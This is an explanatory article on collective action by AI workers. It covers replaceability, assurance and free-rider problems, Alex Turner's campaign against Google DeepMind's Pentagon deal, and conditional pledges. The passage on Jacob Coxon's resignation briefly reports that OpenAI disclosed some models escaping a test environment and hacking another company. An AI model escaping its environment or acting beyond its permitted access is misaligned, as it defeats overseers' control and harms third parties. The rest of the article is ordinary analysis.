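# Collective action by AI workers and researchers: organising, shared release norms and their costs

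## Why one person's refusal often changes little

Much of the case for collective action by AI workers rests on how little a single objector can usually do. Through open letters, strikes and shared rules on releasing models, people who build AI systems try together to influence what their employers make and publish. They include research scientists and engineers, as well as contractors and data workers, who label, rate or moderate the material that companies use to train and check their models. Such organising is older than today's industry. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) traces it in the United States to the 1960s and 1970s, when groups such as Computer People for Peace protested against the Vietnam War at computing conferences.

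The obstacles differ by job. An engineer at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) can decline a task, but management decides what the company builds and can give the task to a colleague or a new hire. A research scientist can withhold a result that looks dangerous, but a rival group may publish it a few months later and take the credit. A contractor's client can end the contract. OpenAI and Google rely on data workers in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, where wages are lower and labour law is weaker. Sum and colleagues add that automation may displace these workers. A foreign engineer in the United States on an H-1B work visa depends on their employer for the right to stay.

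*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how an employee objects to a task, is told it is part of the job, objects again and is then threatened with dismissal. For someone with a mortgage or a family to support, that threat may be enough to make them comply. Some people do leave. The *Primer* gives the example of Jacob Coxon, a Cambridge mathematics graduate who quit Anthropic over AI's threat to humanity and what the company was doing.

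### What engineers have done when they objected

Selling and Strimling (2026) point out in *Shaping AI from within* that research on AI developers is limited and often contradictory. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) give a detailed, though now historical, account of individual objections in *It's about power*. They asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, and what happened next. The survey ran for 87 days from May to August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and drew 115 responses; 21 of the respondents also gave interviews. The researchers recruited through Twitter, programming forums, the Stack Overflow blog and a developer meetup. The study is valuable for its cases, but it cannot show how common such concerns are, because people with a story to tell chose to answer. Only one interviewee worked at a Big Tech company at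 the time.

Military uses worried 17 respondents, privacy 14, advertising 13 and surveillance 11. Fewer mentioned environmental damage, lost jobs or inequality. The outcome depended a good deal on how much of the business a concern called into question. When one engineer reported a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, he got an enthusiastic hearing, and a large investigation traced the fault to a data entry error. The same engineer later objected to a feature that rounded map coordinates, because the rounding would have denied some homeowners insurance. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", for borderline properties, which would trigger a further check. The client refused, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An interviewee at a payday lender never raised his objection, because it amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

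Some interviewees proposed technical fixes. Others made their ethical objections in commercial terms. One machine learning researcher who disliked facial identification steered the project towards a milder use by arguing that the team was too small for the original plan. Several worked badly on purpose, asked for another project, or turned down jobs. An engineer on hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered a rushed update. Many described anxiety or depression in the process. Interviewees rarely mentioned unions, and the only one who had tried to organise had done so alone.

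Money was the most obvious constraint. Respondents with savings or no dependants found it easier to act, and one could afford to leave because of a life insurance payout after his father's death. Immigration status, fear of bad references and hostile managers held others back, and a few did not want to upset friendly bosses. The company's incentives were behind all these constraints. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers could usually spot a problem but lacked the power to get it fixed.

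*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 software developers in Silicon Valley. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens, 74% said they would still build it and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter. The sample was not random and the situation was hypothetical. People also tend to flatter themselves in such answers, so the true rate of refusal may well be lower.

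Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that some developers comply because they believe someone else would do the work anyway. They did not measure this, but some people about to enter the industry do express that belief. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Of six considerations in the job search, pay ranked first and ethics last. When respondents were confronted with a conflict between their stated concerns and the companies they had applied to, a common reply was that the company would just hire someone else.

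### The arithmetic of replacement

Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. MacAskill (2014) sets out a version in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, in which the difference a worker makes is the gap between what that worker would do in a job and what the replacement would do. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, the doctor makes a difference of one life a week. The same reasoning applies to jobs that people have qualms about. If an engineer turns down a post at a petrochemical company, someone else takes it, and emissions probably stay about the same.

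A team of 50 engineers supplies 600 person-months of work a year. If one of them resigns in protest and the company fills the post after three months, the team loses 3 person-months, or 0.5% of a year's work, while the engineer gives up a salary.

If 25 engineers left on the same day and the company could still fill every post in three months, it would lose 75 person-months of work, 25 times as much as when one engineer leaves but no more per person. But hiring might not keep up. If new engineers arrived in pairs, the first after three months and another each month after that, they would supply only 90 of the 300 person-months that the engineers who left would have worked that year, and five posts would still be empty when the next year began.

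| Engineers who leave | Pace of hiring | Person-months lost | Share of the year's work | Loss per leaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Post filled after 3 months | 3 | 0.5% | 3 |
| 25 | All posts filled after 3 months | 75 | 12.5% | 3 |
| 25 | Two hires a month, from the end of month 3 | 210 | 35% | 8.4 |

The average of 8.4 understates what the last person adds. With 24 resignations the loss would be 198 person-months, so the 25th adds 12 person-months, four times the loss from a single resignation on its own. The model is crude. New hires need time to learn the work, which increases the real loss, but managers can reduce it by moving staff from other projects or relying more on AI tools.

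*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) offers a check on the three-month guess for a single vacancy. It compared about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms that had no such death. Unlike most departures, these deaths have nothing to do with how the firm is doing. The firms were still short by 0.34 of a worker on average in the first year afterwards, and by 0.12 in the second. Replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary, whereas earlier surveys of employers had typically put hiring and training at about a month's pay. The cost of each further hire also rose with the number of hires, which supports the assumption in the table's last row. These firms had about 14 employees each, and a famous AI company with many applicants may replace people more easily. Even so, replacement looks slower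 and more expensive than the students' excuse implies.

### When "someone else will do it" fails

In 1975, the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse of a scientist who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because another scientist would otherwise take it. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary, Glover accepts that an act with no effect on the outcome is not wrong, but argues that people excuse their acts on this ground too easily. One mistake is to treat a small share of harm as zero. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits take every lunch, and each bandit is responsible for a lunch's worth of beans.

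That reply works against people who add a little to a harm. It is weaker against an engineer whose replacement would add exactly the same amount, and whether the engineer's argument holds then depends on the facts of the case.

The clearest exception is when the person who refuses has scarce skills. Widder and colleagues interviewed a man who had worked at a marketing consultancy on a model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt. He was the only person on the project with serious programming ability, and he doubted that the firm ever deployed the model after he left. Jäger and colleagues estimate that replacement costs are higher where few people in the local labour market have the skill. An AI researcher who is one of a handful able to run a particular kind of training is usually harder to replace than a web developer.

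A refusal can also matter by causing delay, even when the person who refuses is certain to be replaced. A three-month delay may change a great deal if a safety test, a vote on a new law or a rival's decision to release falls within it, but it changes nothing if the product then ships to the same customers.

Refusal also gives other people information. A contractor told Widder and colleagues he had heard that the client cancelled the project after he quit. He supposed that his departure had made the consulting firm look unable to manage the project. Glover calls the wider pattern a spiral. When a party loses some supporters, the rest think it less likely to succeed and gradually leave too. A resignation can start something similar among colleagues who had kept their doubts to themselves, but often it does not. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said he lost some favourite employees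 over the company's work for US immigration enforcement, but the contract continued.

### Exit, voice and waiting for the others

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it through complaint, argument or protest, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave makes a complaint harder to ignore, but actually leaving removes a critic from the organisation. A respondent to Widder and colleagues who had turned down a contract on ethical grounds regretted it when the company hired someone else. He thought he would have done better to accept the work and do it badly.

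Both responses gain force with numbers, but people who object face a collective action problem, in which the group would gain if everyone acted but each member has reason not to act alone. One source of this problem is free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others have worked to provide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, people are tempted to free ride when their benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, when they would lose more by contributing than they would gain from it, and when their choice hardly affects what others do. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that this problem is worse in larger groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but in a group of a thousand, everyone looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

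The assurance problem is different. Here each person would act if sure that enough others would, and what holds them back is doubt. (On the stricter usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it would count as a coordination problem, because missing information and not conflicting interest stands in the way.)

Suppose a company will drop a project if at least 25 of its 50 engineers refuse to work on it, and each engineer values that outcome at 30 points, whether or not they took part. An engineer who refuses alone loses 40 points, because they will probably lose their job. An engineer who refuses in a group of 25 or more loses 5 points, because the company cannot easily dismiss half the team.

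| Others who refuse | Keep working | Refuse | Refuse, if a clear conscience is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −40 | −30 |
| 24 | 0 | 25 | 35 |
| 30 | 30 | 25 | 35 |

An engineer who expects 30 colleagues to refuse does better by continuing to work and leaving the burden to them, which is free riding. If the satisfaction of having no part in the project adds 10 points to the payoff from refusing, the same engineer prefers to join the 30 but still would not dare to go first. These two problems need different remedies. Free riders need an extra reason to join, such as the good opinion of colleagues. For people who lack assurance, a pledge that binds only once enough people have signed can provide credible information about what the others will do.

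A lone engineer can always refuse to do the work, but cannot stop the project by refusing. Joint action reopens that choice, because the engineer and 24 others can stop the project by refusing together. Each person's act is still the same, but its consequences change for both the project and the person who refuses.

It is hard to say how far AI workers lack assurance about one another, but a survey of students by Abdalla and colleagues gives a hint. Among those who had recently graduated or were about to, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought their field was strongly concerned. Part of that gap may come from the question, since a student who knows that a fifth of the field is strongly concerned could still correctly name a milder view as the typical one. But gaps in the same direction appeared for military work and for harm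 to users' mental health, and people who believe that nobody else is concerned have little reason to ask their colleagues about it.

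## Choosing a demand and finding who can press it

An engineer who wants colleagues to join a protest has to tell them what they would be demanding. The choice of demand affects who will join and whether anyone can tell afterwards if the company met it.

The simplest demand is to stop one contract or project. In 2018, Google staff asked the company to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. This demand is easy to understand, and the company either drops the contract or keeps it. But the next contract may be just as bad. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes two Google employees who were soon protesting against another project, a censored search engine for China. They called opposing projects one at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

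A written rule covers future contracts as well. After Maven, Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that breaks international norms. But a company can rewrite its own rules, and Google removed both prohibitions in February 2025.

Staff can also ask for a right to refuse. The project goes ahead, but people who object can move to other work without losing pay or promotion. This makes later action much easier, even though the company can assign someone else to the project. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 50 engineers, a right to refuse meant that an engineer who refused alone lost 5 points instead of 40. An engineer who valued a clear conscience at 10 points would then gain 5 by refusing, even if no one else did, and 25 such engineers would be enough to stop the project.

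Finally, staff can ask the government to act. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). A law would bind rivals too, so no company would lose business by complying. That makes such a letter easier for executives to sign, and Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed this one. But such a letter requires nothing of the employer, and staff who could slow down a lab have no similar power over Congress.

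| Demand | How to check it | How a company can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one contract | See whether the contract ends | Sell the same service through a reseller |
| Adopt a written rule | Compare the rule with new contracts | Reword or reinterpret the rule |
| Grant a right to refuse | Follow the pay and careers of those who use it | Quietly sideline them |
| Ask government to act | See whether a law passes | Back the idea in public and lobby for a weak version |

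### Demands that words alone cannot satisfy

A dispute in 2026 showed how much the wording of a demand matters. In February the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its model Claude. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), the government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and declared it a "supply-chain risk", a label it had previously applied only to foreign companies. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

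Google followed in April. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, cites press reports of the contract's terms. The parties agreed that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google got no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and it promised to help adjust its safety filters on request. Staff who had asked for "a commitment against killer robots" would have found it hard to prove that Google had refused them one. If they had asked Google not to sign any contract allowing all lawful uses, its refusal would have been clear.

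A demand is easier to check when it names a specific act and a date, and when someone outside the sales team can see whether the company complied. Classified work makes compliance hard to check. Turner supposes that Google's models run on isolated government servers, where Google cannot watch how soldiers use them. Staff can find out whether their employer signed a contract much more easily than what a classified customer did with the product.

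Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that "nothing's changed" about the company's principles, because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot later talk themselves out of it. He has a point, because a balancing test permits any contract whose benefits managers rate highly enough, and nobody who was not involved in the decision can show that the company broke it.

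### Trusted experts or scarce labour

Someone also has to press the demand, and Belfield offers two accounts of how AI activists got results between 2013 and 2019. In one of them they act as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about a subject and whose authority on it others recognise. Nuclear strategists played this part in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Such experts are more persuasive under five conditions:

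1. The issue is uncertain and prominent.
2. They have access to decision-makers and understand them.
3. The field has respected data, and the experts' goals fit those of existing institutions.
4. They step in early, or while officials still treat the matter as technical.
5. They are credible and more united than their opponents.

Belfield thought all five broadly held in 2020. Prominence and access still held in 2026. The Anthropic dispute drew in senators from both parties, and Turner, a research scientist with no management role, got a lunch with Google's chief scientist.

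Data, timing and unity were all less favourable than before. Belfield had warned that there would be no evidence of harm from autonomous weapons until armies used them, and secrecy now makes that evidence hard to collect. According to Turner, even Anthropic's chief executive does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. The technical phase had also passed. A Pentagon memo of 9 January gave all AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use". By May, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's. Hassabis had signed a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, but in January he told staff he was "very comfortable" with the company's approach to defence work, according to a Business Insider report cited by Claw Times.

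Belfield's other account treats AI workers as scarce labour that can bargain. Bargaining power here is the ability to make disagreement costly for the other side while avoiding the costs oneself. It depends on five things:

1. What the company sells.
2. The structure of bargaining, including unions and contracts.
3. How far production relies on skilled staff.
4. The supply of possible replacements, compared with demand.
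5. Workers' commitment to acting together.

Belfield thought in 2020 that the structure of bargaining was the only factor that favoured employers, because few tech workers had unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. That structure still favours employers, despite a union drive at Google DeepMind.

The evidence on how a company's business affects its sensitivity to pressure is mixed. Belfield reasoned that firms serving the public are more sensitive to opinion than firms with a few large clients. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time during the dispute, so consumers may reward a company for refusing. But the government threatened Anthropic's $200 million contract and its business with every military contractor. Google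 had faced no such threat when it gave up Maven, so pressure from its staff now had to outweigh a much larger potential loss.

AI companies still rely heavily on a few skilled people. In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, a new version of Google's main model, was months behind schedule and that several top researchers had left for competing labs. The departures may not have caused the delay, but they suggest that demand for the best researchers still exceeds supply. They are little evidence of how much demand there is for other AI workers. Belfield expected the pool of AI workers to grow and could not tell whether demand would keep up. AI tools that write code may since have made ordinary engineers easier to replace.

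Commitment seems to have fallen. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) sees signs that resistance has weakened since. About 3,000 Google employees signed the 2018 letter against Maven, but only a little over 600 signed a letter against the new Pentagon deal in April 2026. Current and former staff told Fortune that workers had lost leverage. In 2026, AI workers could still be heard as experts, but most of the bargaining power probably lay with a few people at the top.

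### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Turner had reached a similar view by the end of January 2026. Officers of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. He judged that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few stars, but that ten hard-to-replace people might be enough. He then narrowed the ten to one person, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had criticised the immigration authorities in public.

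Suppose, using invented figures, that turning down a government contract would cost a company $600 million in lost sales and retaliation. If each ordinary engineer who leaves costs it $2 million, 100 resignations cost $200 million and the company signs. If each of ten leading researchers costs it $80 million, losing all ten would cost $800 million and the company does better to turn the contract down. But management can break up such a group. Turner imagines it offering senior people $15 million each to stay. If four accept, signing costs $540 million (six departures and four bonuses), and the contract goes ahead. The other six then have less reason to leave, because leaving would no longer stop the contract. This is why Turner relied on Dean alone, although several senior colleagues had signalled that they would back him.

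In February, at Dean's suggestion, Turner emailed the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud and asked them to stop working with DHS. None of them replied. After the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic later that month, he changed his demand and concentrated on preventing a similar deal at Google.

Turner began by posting arguments in a discussion channel for DeepMind staff. One message drew more than 125 heart reactions, and he wrote privately to the people who had reacted. This was an easy way to find supporters, and the reactions let staff see that others shared their doubts. He and a few friends then gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. (Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* gives the number as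 over 100.) The organisers left out surveillance of people outside the United States to improve the petition's chances. Turner later regretted giving that up before negotiations began.

### The poll that never came

Turner also looked for support from outside experts. On the day he read of the ultimatum, he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Stuart Russell, who chairs its steering committee, has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. Turner asked him for a statement and says Russell agreed at once. On stage, Russell was more guarded. He said the association was "likely" to poll its members on whether to support Anthropic's right to refuse, and would try to if there was time. It seemed to him to be up to Google and OpenAI whether to take the same stand.

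Mark Nitzberg, the interim director, was firmer and told the audience that the association would ask its members. In a show of hands, almost everyone favoured a statement. Turner paid $75 to join so that he could vote. He says the plan was for Russell to sign on the association's behalf if two-thirds agreed, and otherwise in his own name. The next morning Turner could not find a ballot, and no poll or statement followed. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI scientist whom Turner had approached, also declined to make a statement.

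According to Turner, Nitzberg said the association needed more time, did not know which principle to cite and was wary of joining a news story about Anthropic. He later said that Anthropic's own statement had made another unnecessary. Lack of time is a fair excuse for missing a deadline two days away, but Google did not sign for another two months. Russell and Nitzberg do not appear to have answered Turner publicly, so their side is known mainly through him. An organiser who hopes to use a professional body in this way would do better to prepare the ballot before asking for a show of hands.

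### From the court brief to the resignation

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief, which lets outsiders advise a court. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. Turner says he brought in eight of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind. He also asked Dean to sign, and Dean did, breaking publicly with Google's silence. Judge Rita Lin later called the government's action "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but it is unclear whether the brief influenced her.

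Turner expected that Dean would need a specific request if he confronted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Turner spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal with two standards. Google's AI would not be used in systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and it would not be used to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already under investigation. "Appropriate" is as vague here as in the contract Google eventually signed, but Turner added ways to check compliance. A neutral auditor would verify it, and a customer who insisted on "all lawful use" would have to show the legal memos behind that claim.

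A review body of seven senior staff would advise on contracts. If executives overruled it, a yearly report to all AI employees would include this. Executives could not dissolve the body without disclosing its outstanding findings. To win over opponents, Turner gave Google's cloud business two of the seven seats and limited any delay to ten days. He also included some minor provisions he was willing to trade away.

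At lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April, Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him an answer. Because a deal could come at any time, a review with no deadline amounted to a refusal.

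Google's deal became public at the end of April. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 pm. Transformer reports that the news surprised staff, because senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in. But Quartz (2026) reports that managers had told DeepMind staff in January that agreements of this kind were coming. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), a shorter version of Turner's account, gives his leaving date as 9 June. He had no job to go to. TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* reported that René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also resigned over the contract.

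### What the campaign may have changed

Turner failed to stop the deal or to get a binding limit into it, but he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant. He quotes a former official who told the New York Times in March that the Google signatures on the brief had added to some officials' fears that the company might back out later. Turner claims some of the credit because he had recruited Dean and others, which seems reasonable. Google also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms on 11 February, after an internal ethics review. Turner can hardly have caused that, since he began campaigning against military contracts two weeks later.

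It is harder to say whether Dean could have stopped the deal. Turner thinks he could have, and infers from the lack of binding terms that Dean never threatened to leave. But Dean may have threatened to leave without success, and Turner does not disclose what they discussed at lunch. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks this meant Dean had in effect already agreed to quit. But the pledge left unclear whether working for a company counts as support when the company's contract merely fails to rule out such weapons.

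Dean left in August to found a company. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams* (2026) describes the departure as friendly, with Google investing in the new company, and Turner acknowledges that no public information links Dean's departure to the Pentagon. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 4% of its market value that day. The drop is some evidence of the leverage Turner had hoped to use, but Google announced at the same time that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day leadership of DeepMind, so the drop can't be attributed to Dean's departure alone.

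Dean seems not to have replied to Turner's account either. But Google did answer its staff in a memo, in which Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026).

### Who should decide what a government may buy

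If Turner's plan had worked, one unelected scientist would have kept a democracy's armed forces from buying a lawful service from Google. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this kind of objection when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Nolan took this as a criticism of Anthropic. *Anthropic and the DoW* (2026) quotes a member of the administration who made a more practical objection, that the military cannot trust a system a private company can switch off at any moment. In September a federal appeals court accepted a related argument and upheld the supply-chain designation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported.

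Google's staff also disagree among themselves. About 600 signed the April letter, a small share of the workforce, and the others may have been content, afraid or busy. The signatories differed too. The letter asked Google to refuse all classified AI contracts, and Turner thought this was the wrong line to draw but signed because he preferred it to no line. One reader of his essay thought that mixing AI safety with immigration politics was counterproductive.

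One reply is that declining to sell something to a government is different from governing. The policy analyst Dean Ball accepted that the Pentagon could insist on its terms, but thought it should enforce them by no longer doing business with firms that refused. The Pentagon had other suppliers in this case. But the reply gets weaker as collective action succeeds. If staff at every frontier lab refused, the government would have nowhere to buy the best models, and their refusal would come close to a veto.

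Elected officials were also divided. Whitesides (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the Pentagon that it should bring any need for new powers to Congress and not settle the matter through "brinkmanship with a single vendor". PBS News quotes Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, calling the Pentagon's conduct unprofessional, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, accusing it of bullying. The Council on Foreign Relations complained that "some men in a room" were setting the terms for military AI with no democratic input. The staff who objected were therefore not defying a law Congress had passed on the subject, but that does not give them a mandate, and voters did elect the president.

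Reis argues more broadly for pressure from inside companies because governments often gain more from relying on powerful firms than from constraining them, so regulation alone is unlikely to prevent harm. This is a good reason to want a further check, but not to entrust it to a handful of senior researchers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t bet that the Pentagon* (2026) reports Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier's warning against assuming that either the Pentagon or Anthropic acts in the public interest, and the same caution applies to employees.

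A well-chosen demand can answer part of the objection. Turner's proposal would have let the chief scientist and a large majority of the review body retire its standards once Congress had legislated on the same uses. A right to refuse doesn't need majority support among staff, because it commits only the people who use it. Colleagues who disagree about military work may still agree on a narrower demand, as the signatories of the March brief did when they defended a competitor against punishment. Asking for legislation leaves the decision with elected officials, who can ignore the request.

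## Getting enough people to commit

Staff who agree on a demand still have to find out whether enough of their colleagues will act on it. In the smallest version of this assurance problem, two engineers share the training work on a project, and the company can continue if one refuses but not if both do. The table shows the result for one engineer, with the same payoffs as before: 30 points for the end of the project, 10 for a clear conscience, and a loss of 5 for refusing together or 40 for refusing alone.

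| | Colleague keeps working | Colleague refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | −30 | 35 |

Whether both engineers are working or both are refusing, neither gains by switching alone. Which of these happens depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, an engineer does better to refuse if the colleague is more than 46% likely to refuse too. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare.

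People usually call the competition between labs a prisoner's dilemma instead, as in the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. The two engineers would be in one if the company paid a bonus worth 40 points to whoever stayed after the other refused, because 40 is more than 35. Believing each other is enough in an assurance game, but people in a prisoner's dilemma also need a penalty or a reward, since each has a reason to break the promise once the other has kept it.

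People in larger groups need to be more confident that others will join them. In the team of 50, any one engineer is unlikely to be the 25th, whose refusal ends the project. If 25 others refuse, the project ends anyway, so joining them costs an engineer 5 points and brings only a clear conscience. If too few refuse, joining costs 30 points. An engineer should therefore refuse only if at least 86% sure that enough others will. As a result, a team can easily stay at work even when almost everyone in it would like to refuse together.

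### Why turnout misleads

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people who might start a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, the next a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and soon all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then raised the second person's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else now needs at least two others to be rioting already.

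The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper might describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as a group of respectable citizens with one troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

An organiser with one signature on a letter therefore can't tell whether the rest of the office disagrees or is waiting for others to sign. Granovetter's example also suggests whom to approach. Making the most reluctant person in the second crowd slightly more willing would change nothing, but one person willing to go second would bring out everybody. A gap further along matters less. If the person with threshold 50 had needed 51 others to join first, the riot would have stopped at 50 people. Real offices are more complicated because people pay more attention to what particular colleagues do than to how many have joined.

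The economist Timur Kuran studied a related problem he called preference falsification, in which people misstate their views in public because honesty would harm them in some way. When many people do this, even they may not know how common their real view is, and opinion can seem to change suddenly.

Something like this happened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The same day Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also warned the public that week. Coxon's resignation was probably not the only cause. In July OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked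 another company, and the letter on pacing AI development followed soon after. Posting a warning is also much less risky than refusing to work.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later started another lab, wrote beside his signature that the July letter "helps establish common knowledge" that labs might need ways to coordinate, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. But people can know that their colleagues agree with them and still be afraid of being one of only three people who sign. A survey doesn't address that fear, which is the starting point of Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*.

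### Promises that depend on other people

An assurance contract deals with the fear by making the promise conditional. Crowdfunding sites use one when they collect money for a project only if pledges reach a target. The 50 engineers could each sign a promise to stop work on the project if at least 25 of them sign. If only 20 do, everyone keeps working and nobody has lost anything.

A conditional promise removes doubt, but it doesn't stop free riding. An engineer who expects plenty of signatures and doesn't care about a clear conscience still does better by not signing.

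In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, which pays people who signed if too few others do. At least in simple cases, this makes signing the better choice whatever others do. For example, ten people would each gain $100 from a project that costs $800, and an organiser asks each of them for $80. If anyone declines, the organiser refunds everyone who paid and gives each of them an extra $5. A person who signs therefore gains $5 if someone else declines, or $20 if the other nine sign and the project goes ahead.

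One proposal was to offer engineers at AI labs a contract under which all the signers would resign if 90% of engineers signed by the end of 2024, and each signer would get $500 if fewer did. An engineer with no intention of leaving could sign just for the $500, expecting the plan to fail. If enough engineers did this, the count would reach 90% but few of the signers would intend to resign. The organiser can't hold resignations in advance the way Tabarrok's organiser holds the $80.

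Conditional signing still has a much smaller downside than signing openly. For example, an engineer might see a 40% chance that enough colleagues will sign. Being named would do her 5 points of harm in a large group and 40 in a small one, and signing through a secure system would take effort equivalent to 1 point of harm.

| How the engineer signs | Cost if enough sign | Cost if too few sign | Expected cost |
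|---|---|---|---|
| Openly | 5 | 40 | 26 |
| Conditionally, names safe | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Conditionally, 10% chance of a leak | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |

The engineer's decision also depends on the expected gain from signing. If this signature is unlikely to change the outcome, the gain is a 40% chance of a clear conscience, worth 4 points. That outweighs an expected loss of 3 points but not one of 5.4. A leak risk of just over 4% is enough to deter the engineer.

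Cashman gets a similar result from a formal model. He assumes that a committed group, the vanguard, will sign whatever happens, and that a longer list makes each name on it safer. In his illustration, the vanguard is a fifth of the population, and the names are released only if at least 70% sign. If the harm of being named alone is set at 1, other people speak openly only if speaking is worth at least 0.40 to them, but with a conditional contract 0.31 is enough. Under his formula for trust, however, the same numbers mean that the contract loses its advantage unless signers are more than 96% sure that whoever holds the names is honest.

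Both examples use invented figures, but they illustrate the same weakness. A leak does the most harm when few people have signed, and those few are the people the contract is meant to protect. Cashman also identifies cases where a conditional contract is useless. If an employer can punish 100 people as easily as one, a longer list protects nobody. If the vanguard is already large enough to reach the threshold, the contract only adds paperwork. And without any vanguard, the campaign in his model never starts.

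### A pledge to pause and a contract to resign

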